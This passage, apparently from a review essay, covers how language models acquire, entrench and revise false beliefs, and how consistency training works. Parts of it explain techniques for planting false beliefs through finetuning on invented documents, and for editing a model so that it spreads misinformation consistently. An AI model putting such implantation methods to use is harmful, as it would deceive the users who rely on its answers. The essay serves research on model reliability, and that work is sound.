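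This containment leaves the model's beliefs inconsistent as a whole, because it believes *f* in one fragment and ¬*f* in another. It also blocks inferences, including good ones. An agent with a single belief set that believes *p* and believes *q* must believe "*p* and *q*". A fragmented agent may believe *p* in one fragment and *q* in another without ever believing both together, so it cannot draw conclusions that need both premises. The barrier that keeps *f* away from the scans would also keep a useful fact about scans away from a question that arose in the wrong context.

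Fragmentation is also easy to abuse as an explanation, because almost any pattern of contradictory answers fits some division into fragments. It explains a model's behaviour only if independent evidence shows where the boundaries lie. A useful hypothesis would predict in advance which wordings or topics bring out *f* and which bring out ¬*f*, and it would fail if the answers varied at random.

Programmers used a related device before AGM existed. Almeida and Casals describe early AI systems with context-layered databases, in which a change could take effect in one layer without disturbing the others. They also warn that any local update can look harmless while creating a conflict elsewhere that nobody has checked for.

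Consistency pressure removes the barrier between fragments if it compares answers from different ones. The model then has to reconcile *f*, *b*, *c* and *e*, which fragmentation had let it avoid. AGM belief sets don't help, because AGM has only one inconsistent belief set, and merging the fragments produces it regardless of what the model believed before. Belief bases preserve the original beliefs even when they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the repair of an inconsistent base consolidation, and describes it as removing enough of the more dispensable beliefs to restore consistency. Unlike AGM revision, consolidation gives no priority to what the agent learned last, so the model can give up *e* as well. It can drop the ten percent claim, or the scan results, or both its trust in scans and its belief that they can locate seizures.

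## How repetition in training text makes a false claim firmly held

The strengths in the brain example were assumed. In a real model, these strengths come from training, most obviously from repetition. Researchers often measure how confident repetition makes a model, but they much less often measure what it takes to change the model's answer afterward.

### Simulated authors who disagree

Nobody can list the beliefs of everyone who contributed to a model's training text. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, got round this by inventing the authors. They also invented a language for the authors to write in, with 200 names and two relations. One way to read it is to treat the names as tennis players and the relations as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". Every sentence compares two players, and four rules make up the whole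 logic:

- Nobody is taller than themselves.
- If Ann is taller than Bea, then Bea is not taller than Ann.
- If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cleo, then Ann is taller than Cleo.
- "Ann is taller than Bea" means the same as "Bea is shorter than Ann".

Each simulated author ranks some of the players by height and has no opinion about the others. A ranking can't contradict itself and contains everything that follows from it, so each author has a consistent belief set in the AGM sense. The authors write texts that state only what they believe and often contain small arguments, such as two comparisons and a conclusion drawn from them.

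Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, and each society wrote 101,000 texts. In half the societies, authors could state any comparison they believed. In the other half, they could compare only players who were fairly close together in their ranking, so a reader had to infer the other comparisons. Betz and Richardson then trained one small model from scratch on each society's texts, so the model had no other source of beliefs.

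To find out what a model believed, they hid the relation between two names and looked at the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this credence with the vote ratio, which scores each author 1 for asserting the sentence, 0 for denying it and 0.5 for having no view or being unable to express one, and then takes the average:

VR(*s*) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

When more than two thirds of the authors had a view they could express, the model's credence was close to the vote ratio. If 80 percent of authors said that Ann was taller than Bea, the model's credence was usually near 0.8. The typical gap was 0.10 to 0.15 (a mean squared difference of 0.010 to 0.024), depending on the kind of society.

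The match was much worse for sentences that few authors had a view on. In societies of five authors who could state anything they believed, some comparisons had no author with an opinion. The vote ratio for these is 0.5 by definition, but the mean squared difference was 0.179, which corresponds to credences of around 0.08 or 0.92. The models were therefore confident about comparisons that nobody had made. They may have been combining different authors' comparisons, as the transitivity rule allows. So frequency predicts confidence well for claims that most authors discuss, which includes any popular claim, but a model can also be confident about claims that are not frequent.

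### The discursive dilemma

A model that follows the share of authors who accept each claim can contradict itself even if none of the authors do. Suppose three authors write about the brain, and all accept that *f* (people use only ten percent of their brains), *b* (scans measure activity correctly) and *e* (scans show activity throughout the brain) cannot all be true.

| Author | *f* | *b* | *e* |
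|---|---|---|---|
| Columnist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scan sceptic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neurologist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share who assert it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The columnist believes the ten percent claim and trusts scanners, and so assumes that scans show only small patches of activity. The sceptic believes the claim but has seen the scans, and concludes that scanners are inaccurate. The neurologist trusts the scanners and has seen the scans, and so rejects the claim. Each author is consistent, but a model that accepts whatever most authors assert will believe that the claim is true, that scanners are accurate and that scans show more than small patches of activity. These three beliefs contradict one another, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

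If each author is consistent, the majority views can contradict each other only when at least three sentences are involved. If just two sentences conflicted and each had a majority, at least one author would belong to both majorities and so be inconsistent. The problem extends beyond this example. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure solves the relevant kind of aggregation problem in general.

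The trained models contradicted themselves, and some violated up to a fifth of the transitivity constraints that Betz and Richardson checked. Models tended to violate more constraints when their authors' vote ratios also violated more (a correlation of 0.54). Betz and Richardson conclude that the voting causes the contradictions, since they see no other explanation. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation between models, so other causes, such as imperfect learning, may also contribute.

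Their test for a contradiction is also stricter than probability theory requires. It takes three sentences that cannot all be true and counts a violation if the two lowest credences add up to more than 1. Credences of 2/3 in each of *f*, *b* and *e* fail this test, but they are coherent as probabilities, and someone who thought each of the three authors equally likely to be right would hold them. The credences of a model that reproduces the vote shares may therefore express reasonable uncertainty, and its answers contradict each other only when each credence has to become a yes or a no. Consistency pressure that compares yes-or-no answers would force a definite answer to a question that the training text had left unresolved.

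### A model that trains on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson next tried to remove the contradictions without outside help. Their method draws on reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which a person repeatedly adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together. At each step, the procedure samples 200 sentences that the model believes strongly and has the model continue them. Because the model was trained on texts containing arguments, its continuations tend to include things that follow from the prompts. The procedure keeps the sentences from these continuations that the model scores as most probable, hides the relation in each one, and trains the model to fill it in. Betz and Richardson ran this procedure four separate times on each model, for 600 steps each time.

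Models contradicted themselves much less after training on their own arguments. In models trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed a lot and could state only some of their beliefs, violations of transitivity fell from roughly 15 percent to less than 4 percent. More training alone doesn't explain this, since further training on the authors' original texts produced no comparable improvement. The improvement seems to have come from the models' arguments. The models sometimes wrote conclusions to which they gave a low credence, and training on those conclusions raised it. The models also didn't become consistent just by turning vague, because in many of them credences became less extreme at first but then gradually more extreme again.

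The models' credences also changed most at the start, then less and less, and their distance from the initial beliefs levelled off. Models that started with the most contradictions moved furthest. In belief revision terms, this resembles consolidation, the repair of an inconsistent belief base, more than AGM revision, because the models receive no new sentence from outside.

Betz and Richardson call the final belief state "epistemically superior", but they measured only coherence. The invented players have no real heights, so no ranking is true or false. Betz and Richardson list this lack of a ground truth as a limitation.

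Suppose most of the authors a model learns from are wrong. Ten authors write about the brain: four columnists, four sceptics and two neurologists. Eight assert the false claim that people use only ten percent of their brains (*f*), six assert a truth *b*, and six assert another truth *e*. Any two of these claims imply that the third is false. A model that follows these shares has credences of about 0.8 in *f* and 0.6 in each of *b* and *e*. The self-training procedure takes its prompts from strong beliefs, so *f* will usually serve as a premise. The model will then infer from *f* and *b* that *e* is false, or from *f* and *e* that *b* is false. It will less often infer from *b* and *e* that *f* is false. Its beliefs will probably become consistent by keeping the ten percent claim and losing one of the truths. Betz and Richardson did not run this test, but their design suggests that a popular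 claim could become entrenched because the procedure reasons from confident beliefs and so protects them.

A model whose beliefs are mostly right could plausibly get closer to the truth by working through enough of their implications, if truths usually have more connections than falsehoods. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a theory of this kind and reports experiments that link coherence to accuracy. Working through implications is less likely to correct a misconception that most of the training text supports and few other beliefs contradict.

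In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. This experiment has the ground truth that the tennis-player example lacks, but it involves no self-training. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest of the four main models gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, compared with the 50 percent expected from matching the text. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when false-rule solutions made up 60 percent of the text, and in 90 percent of pairs when they made up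 80 percent. The correct solution did gain an advantage over one false rule of a different design, so consistency does not protect every error.

A popular misconception is more like the false rule than the random errors, because everyone who repeats it makes the same mistake. More training does not reliably correct it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different stages of training on surprising truths and common misconceptions, and found that they did not steadily get better at telling what is true from what sounds true.

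### Documents that say the claim is false

In Betz and Richardson's study, each author either asserts a comparison or denies it. Real documents also repeat a claim in order to reject it, and those documents should count as votes against the claim. Experiments published in 2026 found that language models can instead count them in its favor, an effect the experimenters named Negation Neglect.

The researchers began with six invented claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated varied documents that treated each claim as true, as in synthetic document finetuning (SDF), then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document warning that the story was fabricated. They finetuned a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, separately on each claim. To measure belief,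 they asked 50 questions per claim, including some meant to detect a model that had only learned to repeat the words.

| Condition | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 2.5% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Finetuning on documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no finetuning | 15.3% |

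The warnings made almost no difference to what the model learned, even when the experimenters put one before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in a prompt (last row), so the failure lies in what finetuning stores. *Believe It or Not* (2025) had already reported that a disclaimer at the top of a document does not prevent belief. The newer experiments found the same for much heavier warnings and for other labels. When documents described a claim as fiction or as having a 3 percent chance of being true, a smaller model still came to believe it more than 97 percent of the time.

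The wording of the denial made a large difference. When the experimenters wrote new documents with the negation inside the sentence, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief fell to 0 percent for one of the two claims tested and 7 percent for the other, which was that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, works as a dentist. The model denied this second claim in open conversation but still tended to fill in "dentist" when asked to complete a sentence about him. The experimenters attributed this to an association between the name and the profession. When they stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6 percent.

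In Betz and Richardson's models, a claim gained credence when authors asserted it. In the Negation Neglect experiments, a claim gained credence because the sentence stating it kept appearing, even though nobody asserted it on balance. "Popular" therefore has to mean often stated, whether or not the claim is asserted. An article that sets out the ten percent myth for a page and then labels it false might strengthen the myth, while one that repeats "people do not use only ten percent of their brains" should not.

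The experimenters think training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. To test this, they finetuned a model on documents saying that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, with repeated warnings that the claim was false, and at the same time trained it to deny the eruption in conversation. The model learned to do both, and it predicted new documents of this kind as well as a model that believed the claim, so fitting the text did not require believing it. But when the experimenters stopped training the model on denials and continued with the documents, its belief in the eruption quickly rose. They accept that their explanation is partial, because they do not know where the preference for "true" comes from.

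Several readers objected that the effect can't apply to all training, since models have read a great deal about Harry Potter and still know he is fictional. The experimenters replied that the cases are hard to compare, because many documents also describe the books and films as fiction. They also recalled an informal trial, left out of the paper, that used equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents negating it within the sentence. For the most outlandish claims, belief ended up near zero. If that result holds up, a model's existing knowledge, and not just repetition, can determine which of two equally frequent messages it believes.

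### Repeating falsehoods to a model that knows better

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportion of false statements in the training text. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, written in many styles, from news reports to forum posts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as the claim that the tiger is the fastest animal.

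When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 percent when 90 or 100 percent were. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one rather than becoming undecided. Individual beliefs tended to flip suddenly after long periods without change. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models gave the false answer well under half the time, whereas a vote count would predict a tie. This is plausibly because these models, unlike Betz and Richardson's, had already learned the truth before they were trained on the falsehoods.

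Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify their false answers. Early in training, the models gave fluent, relevant reasons, such as that helium has four protons, to support the false claim that its atomic number is 4. This is a small case of logical spread because the model made up a second falsehood to support the first, though only when asked for a justification. Later in training, the models still gave the false answer but could no longer argue for it, and their justifications broke down into repetition and fragments.

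The study's closest measure of resistance comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal activity with the corresponding activity from a clean copy. Patching sometimes restored the correct preference, but it helped less when the model preferred the false answer more strongly. The correlation between the strength of that preference and the benefit of patching was −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model and −0.58 in the smallest. These results concern resistance to changes in activations, which may not predict whether a good argument would change the model's answer.

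They also found that false training shifted concrete, common facts more than specialised ones or ones tied to a particular time. This counts against a simple link between frequency and entrenchment, which would make common facts the hardest to move. The comparison is rough because the original training text of these models is not public, so "common" is a judgement rather than a count.

### Confidence without resistance

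Direct answers can also overstate how far a model relies on a claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeating each false claim 1,000 times. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. Each model then played a guessing game in which it answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule used its answers to choose one of eight cards. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models given the same amount of true training.

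In the game, the models' accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so they had not simply gone back to the truth. Many of the extra errors were cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one. Tian and Rizoiu point out that answers that partly fit Paris and partly fit Berlin can lead the rule to a third city. The models seem to hold both beliefs and use whichever one the question brings out. In terms of the brain example, *f* would be prominent in the trivia fragment and almost absent from the reasoning that depends on it.

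A model can also hold a correct belief that is easy to dislodge. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether true statements were correct, then asked again after a prompt containing 100 statements about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country. The models often withdrew more than half of the truths they had accepted. Statements from well-known fiction generally caused fewer withdrawals. The invented statements do not contradict the truths, so under AGM's vacuity postulate an agent that accepted them would keep all its earlier beliefs. Dies and colleagues did not vary how often the models had seen the truths in training, so the study cannot show whether repetition would have made those beliefs more stable.

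Repeating a claim in a prompt can also make a model favor it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse the preference. If a few repetitions in a prompt can outweigh a credible source, repeating a denial may just as easily outweigh a claim that is firmly held because of repetition.

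An experiment could separate confidence from entrenchment by holding confidence fixed. Researchers could train models to hold several false claims with equal confidence, some through many repetitions and others through a few documents that tie the claim to things the model already believes. They could then give each model true statements that jointly rule its claim out, as *b* and *e* rule out the ten percent claim, and see which beliefs it gives up. If the often-repeated claims survived better, repetition would be a source of entrenchment in its own right. If the well-connected claims survived better, the number of repetitions would matter much less than the claim's links to other beliefs.

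## Training for consistency: solvers, implications and self-agreement

Any method that makes a model's answers agree with one another needs a way to decide which answer to change. In AGM the entrenchment ordering determines this, but nobody has such an ordering for a language model. Designers have mostly weighed the model's confidence in an answer against the number of other answers that changing it would disturb. In some settings they declare certain claims true.

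### Solvers that flip answers

An early system, *BeliefBank*, corrected a model's answers without changing the model. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. A separate program, a weighted MaxSAT solver, then corrected the stored answers using 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish". Changing an answer carried a penalty that grew with the model's confidence, and breaking a rule carried a penalty too. The solver looked for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty. This is additive scoring, as in the brain example, except that the rules have finite weights, so the solver can break a rule instead of changing an answer.

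Macaw's answers included, for instance, both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate, which the rules don't allow. Rejecting the plant answer would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver changed the vertebrate answer to false. Across the whole test, the solver raised F1, an accuracy score that falls when a model labels falsehoods true or truths false, from 69.3 to 85.8. Consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed, rose from 72.5 percent to about 95 percent. When the researchers also gave the model its relevant earlier answers before each new question, F1 reached 86.6.

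The same arithmetic sometimes made the solver reject a correct answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. The solver had weak rules that treated each of these traits as slight evidence of being a cat. It concluded that a rat is a cat because these rules together outweighed both Macaw's correct answer and a strong rule against that conclusion.

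The conditions also favoured the truth. Macaw affirmed about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it affirmed were true. Many of its errors were oddities such as "a poodle is a bathroom", which conflict with many other beliefs without supporting any. A popular misconception, by contrast, is likely to have other beliefs that depend on it. The researchers had also filtered the main rules for accuracy, so the solver used knowledge from outside the model.

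*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that replaces the prepared rules with a second model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Suppose the first model's top-ranked answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the Afghan answer to Kabul, the first model's second-ranked answer, because that carries a smaller penalty than changing the Georgian one.

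On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the same size of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. The starting scores differ from those of Kassner and colleagues, so only the gains within each study are comparable. Mitchell and colleagues also gave the solver BeliefBank's own rules instead of the estimated ones. This raised this model's consistency further, to 0.934, but its F1 was only 0.862, lower than with the estimated rules.

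### Deductive Closure Training

A solver of this kind corrects a list of answers and leaves the model as it was. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used a similar calculation to decide what to train the model on. The name refers to the logical closure that defines an AGM belief set. The method has four steps:

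1. Take a seed statement, either from an outside source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to list statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it. The standard prompts ask for three of each.
3. Ask the model how probable each statement is, including the seed. Then consider every way of labelling the statements true or false, rule out any labelling that accepts the seed but rejects an implication or accepts a contradiction, and choose the most probable labelling that remains.
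4. Finetune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking tasks, the training can also include examples that correctly call the other statements false.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. In the unsupervised version, the model generated its own seeds, without labels showing which were true.

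| Llama-2-7B on CREAK | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 71.7% |
| Trained only on seeds it rated as probable | 80.0% |
| Trained on implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| Full unsupervised method | 83.5% |

Removing the consistency step lowered performance by six points, so choosing a consistent labelling seems to matter. But the model improved by more than eight points when it trained only on its own confident seeds, without implications. Over three runs, the full method was not significantly better than this simpler training.

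A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The prompted model called both claims true in 34.4 percent of pairs. Training on seeds alone reduced this to 20.4 percent, and adding only contradictions to the seeds reduced it to 12.0 percent. The two trained versions had almost the same accuracy, 72.2 and 72.0 percent, and each got both claims right in 47.6 percent of pairs. The extra training on contradictions made the model less likely to accept incompatible claims but no better at telling which was true.

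### How firmly a falsehood must be held to survive

To work through the scoring rule in the third step by hand, let the seed *f* be the ten percent claim, and let *p* be the probability the model gives it. The model generates two implications, "most of the brain goes unused" and "nobody uses half of their brain", and gives each a probability of 0.3.

If *f* is true, both implications must be true as well, so only one labelling is allowed. Its score is

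*p* × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09*p*

If *f* is false, the implications can be true or false. The best labelling makes both false and scores

(1 − *p*) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49(1 − *p*)

The method accepts *f* when 0.09*p* is greater than 0.49(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds 0.49/0.58, about 0.845. A model that gives *f* a probability of 0.8 therefore drops it, while a model that gives it 0.9 keeps it and labels both implications true, although it had thought each of them probably false. The second model then trains on all three statements, so it gains two more false beliefs and loses the doubts that might have led it to reject the misconception.

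More implications raise the threshold quickly:

| Implications, each with probability 0.3 | *f* survives if its own probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.9998 |

The general condition uses odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). If the implications have probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the method accepts *f* when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

where *r*ᵢ is (1 − *q*ᵢ)/*q*ᵢ if the model thinks the implication improbable, and 1 otherwise. An implication at 0.3 multiplies the odds that *f* needs by 7/3, and a contradiction that the model believes at 0.7 does the same. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is additive scoring again.

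This is why several weakly held truths can outweigh a moderately held falsehood. With three implications held at 0.3 and three contradictions at 0.7, the threshold is about 0.994, so the method rejects a misconception held at 0.95 but keeps one held at 0.999. Enough further objections would outweigh any probability short of 1. But the method considers only the few statements the model generates from each seed and ignores everything else the model knows about brains, so a strongly held falsehood has to outweigh only those few.

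The content of those objections matters as much as their number. People who repeat the ten percent claim also tend to repeat that most of the brain goes unused. If a model has learned both claims and gives the second a probability of 0.6, that implication doesn't count against *f*. If every implication is like this, and the model doesn't believe any of the contradictions, *f* survives at any probability above 0.5. Two implications may also be near-paraphrases, as the two in this example almost are. Multiplying their probabilities then counts one doubt twice, as happened with the brain scans and the seizures.

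The method can reject true seeds too. Believing an implication never helps the seed, because the model can accept the implication whether or not the seed is true, but a single improbable implication can get the seed rejected. Suppose a true claim has a probability of 0.9 and five implications. The model is certain of four, but the fifth doesn't actually follow from the claim, and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. The claim needs odds of more than 19 to 1 to be accepted, but has only 9 to 1. Such mistaken implications are fairly common. When Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated implications and contradictions by hand, only 74 were valid. After an optional step in which the model checks its own inferences, 33 remained, of which 27 were valid.

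Mitchell and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in their solver. They added a correction that gives a higher score when a belief and its implication are both true than when the belief is false, and it consistently improved ConCoRD's results. The correction protects a true belief from one bad inference, but it probably also protects a misconception whose consequences mostly sound plausible.

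### A seed fixed as true

Developers can also use Deductive Closure Training to edit a model, by giving it a new claim as the seed and having it generate the implications. The method then fixes the seed's label as true. No labelling in which *f* is false is allowed, so the calculation above loses its second branch and its threshold. This amounts to giving *f* infinite strength, as radical revision does. The method discards every generated statement that conflicts with the seed, whatever probability the model assigned it, and trains on the seed and its implications.

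In one example from Akyürek and colleagues, the false seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". The model can combine this with the true fact that the steam train was invented in the UK, and conclude that country music and the steam train come from the same country. This is logical spread in the strict sense, because the conclusion follows from the two premises.

Much of what the model generates does not strictly follow from the edit. Given the false claim that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a bat-and-ball game popular in Finland, the model inferred that Billups was born in Finland. That does not follow, since people play sports from other countries. In a hand-checked sample, only 30 to 36 percent of the generated statements were strict logical implications, though Akyürek and colleagues judged 69 to 78 percent plausible given the edit.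 Training on the generated statements spreads the falsehood further through the model's beliefs than consistency requires. An AGM agent would have no reason to change its belief about Billups's birthplace unless it already held a firm rule connecting sports with nationality.

To measure the spread, Akyürek and colleagues used MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that can only be answered by combining a new counterfactual fact with another fact. For example, a model that learns that the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak should also name a different person as the prime minister's wife. After ten edits, models finetuned only on the new facts answered 0.7 percent of such questions correctly, while models trained with the best version of Deductive Closure Training answered 41.7 percent correctly. After 1,000 edits, the figures were 4.1 and 15.4 percent. So the models seldom worked out the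 consequences of a new fact unless training spelled them out, and even then they answered most questions incorrectly.

The Reversal Curse test measures a simpler skill, whether a model trained on a fact can answer the reversed question. A model trained that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence often can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is. After ordinary finetuning, accuracy on reversed parent-child questions was 2.2 percent. Deductive Closure Training raised it to 48.3 percent, but lowered accuracy on the original questions from 95.3 to 87.9 percent. For descriptions, such as naming the ninth Chancellor of Germany after training on "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", accuracy on reversed questions rose only from 3.7 to 10.7 percent. Because a fact and its reverse are about as closely connected as two statements can be, these results suggest that training on a false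 claim alone will produce little logical spread.

The editing mode works the same way whether the seed is true or false. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to make a model produce logically consistent misinformation.

### Keeping only the answers that agree

A model can also disagree with itself about a single answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. They finetuned only on the cases where the answer and the judgement agreed, then repeated the process. After three rounds, Alpaca-30B's average consistency across six tasks had risen from 65 to 94 percent.

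When a model's answer conflicts with its own judgement, both drop out of the training data. This strengthens whatever the model already favours. Suppose, in a simplified case, that a model writes a false answer 70 percent of the time and the true answer otherwise, and that as a judge it also favours the false answer 70 percent of the time. If the two are independent, it approves its own false answer in 49 percent of trials and its own true answer in 9 percent. Only these cases remain, so about 84 percent of the training examples are false. If the model had favoured the truth by the same margin, about 84 percent would have been true.

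In Li and colleagues' experiments, the filter mostly helped. In one task, the model had to change a single number in an equation so that it gave a new total. The model's accuracy in writing answers rose from 44.1 to 63.1 percent after the first round of training but fell to 47.5 percent by the third, while consistency continued to rise, from 82.4 to 97.0 percent. In a smaller model, Alpaca-7B, consistency improved but the quality of the answers sometimes didn't. Li and colleagues suspect this was because too many of the answers that passed the filter were poor.

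Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, put the rules directly into the training objective, producing models they call LoCo-LMs. If *f* implies *q*, the only forbidden combination is *f* true and *q* false, and the model pays a penalty that depends on how much probability it gives that combination:

loss = −log(1 − P(*f*) × (1 − P(*q*)))

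This formula also determines which belief gives way. A small decrease in P(*f*) reduces the loss in proportion to 1 − P(*q*), and a small increase in P(*q*) reduces it in proportion to P(*f*). If P(*f*) is 0.9 and P(*q*) is 0.3, these factors are 0.7 and 0.9, so training pushes harder towards accepting *q*. If P(*f*) is 0.6 instead, they are 0.7 and 0.6, so it pushes harder towards giving up *f*. Leaving aside side effects inside the network, training pushes harder against whichever the model holds less firmly, its belief in *f* or its disbelief in *q*, and each further implausible implication adds another push against *f*.

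Calanzone and colleagues point out that this loss alone can harm accuracy, because a model can satisfy "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" by treating "a daffodil is a flower" as false. They therefore fix known facts as true, so that the loss raises the probability of each fact and its consequences. If one of the supposed facts is a misconception, the loss raises the probability of its consequences in the same way.

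A LoCo-LM trained on facts about seven plants and animals scored an F1 of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.99 on the 85 plants and animals in BeliefBank's main test. ConCoRD scored 0.91 on both measures. Ordinary finetuning on the same facts taught the model to answer "false" to almost everything, which gave it an F1 of 0.03 but a consistency of 0.72. The consistency score counts only rules whose condition the model labels true, so a model can score quite well even if it has learned almost none of the facts.

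### Internal Coherence Maximization and its critics

More recent methods rely less on logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a large set of claims true or false without any human answers. It looks for labels that predict one another. If *D* is a set of labelled claims, its score is

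*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, *I*(*D*) counts logical conflicts, and α sets the balance between them. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the existing labels, and repairs any conflict by trying every consistent combination of labels for the two claims involved. It keeps the new set if the score improves, and occasionally if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. In a conflict, the search therefore changes the label that fits worst with the rest of the set, which may be an old one. Finally, the model trains on the labels.

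Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 90.9 percent accuracy when trained on ICM's labels and 92.0 percent when trained on the true labels. This is the best evidence so far that a method based on agreement can identify the truth even when a false claim is popular. Mutual prediction contributed most to the result. Logical consistency contributed little, since removing the conflict count made the results only moderately worse.

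*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* contains an example that helps explain how this could happen. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest never use it. Overall, 35 percent of people choose mustard for burgers and 35 percent choose ketchup for fries, but the two choices are unrelated among people who don't use mayonnaise. Mustard and ketchup are each more popular than mayonnaise, but only 17.5 percent of people choose both, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. True answers could similarly beat misconceptions that are individually more popular, provided that the truths go together and the misconceptions don't. For example, knowing that someone believes bats are blind is little help in predicting whether they accept the ten percent claim. A set of false beliefs from one conspiracy theory or school of alternative medicine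 would be harder to displace, because those beliefs predict one another very well.

The TruthfulQA result calls for caution for two reasons. The benchmark has been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen its answers during pretraining. ICM also depends on the model already having a strong idea of the property it is judging. When Wen and colleagues defined a "better" poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

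Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that such methods may find a property other than truth. Labels can fit together because they track what is true, what most people believe, or which political side a claim favours. The researchers built tests in which another property was more prominent than truth. On LIAR, a set of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, they asked for factual correctness, but almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a set of maths problems, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation had a smaller effect.

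These tests used probes and several prompting methods, but not ICM itself. One of the prompting methods repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. According to earlier work that Canavan and colleagues cite, this method produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. It failed on LIAR as well, which suggests that ICM might, though nobody has shown that it does. For a popular misconception, "most people believe this" is the kind of competing property that could take the place of "this is true".

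### Whether consistency makes a model more accurate

In most of these experiments, accuracy rose along with consistency. Akyürek and colleagues offer a proof, their Proposition 1, that training on implications improves accuracy under certain conditions. It covers a simplified method with one implication per seed, unlimited seeds and no consistency check. Take a question *q* that the model generates from a seed question. The proof makes two assumptions:

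- However *q* came up, the model's answer to the seed question was correct with a probability of at least *p*\*.
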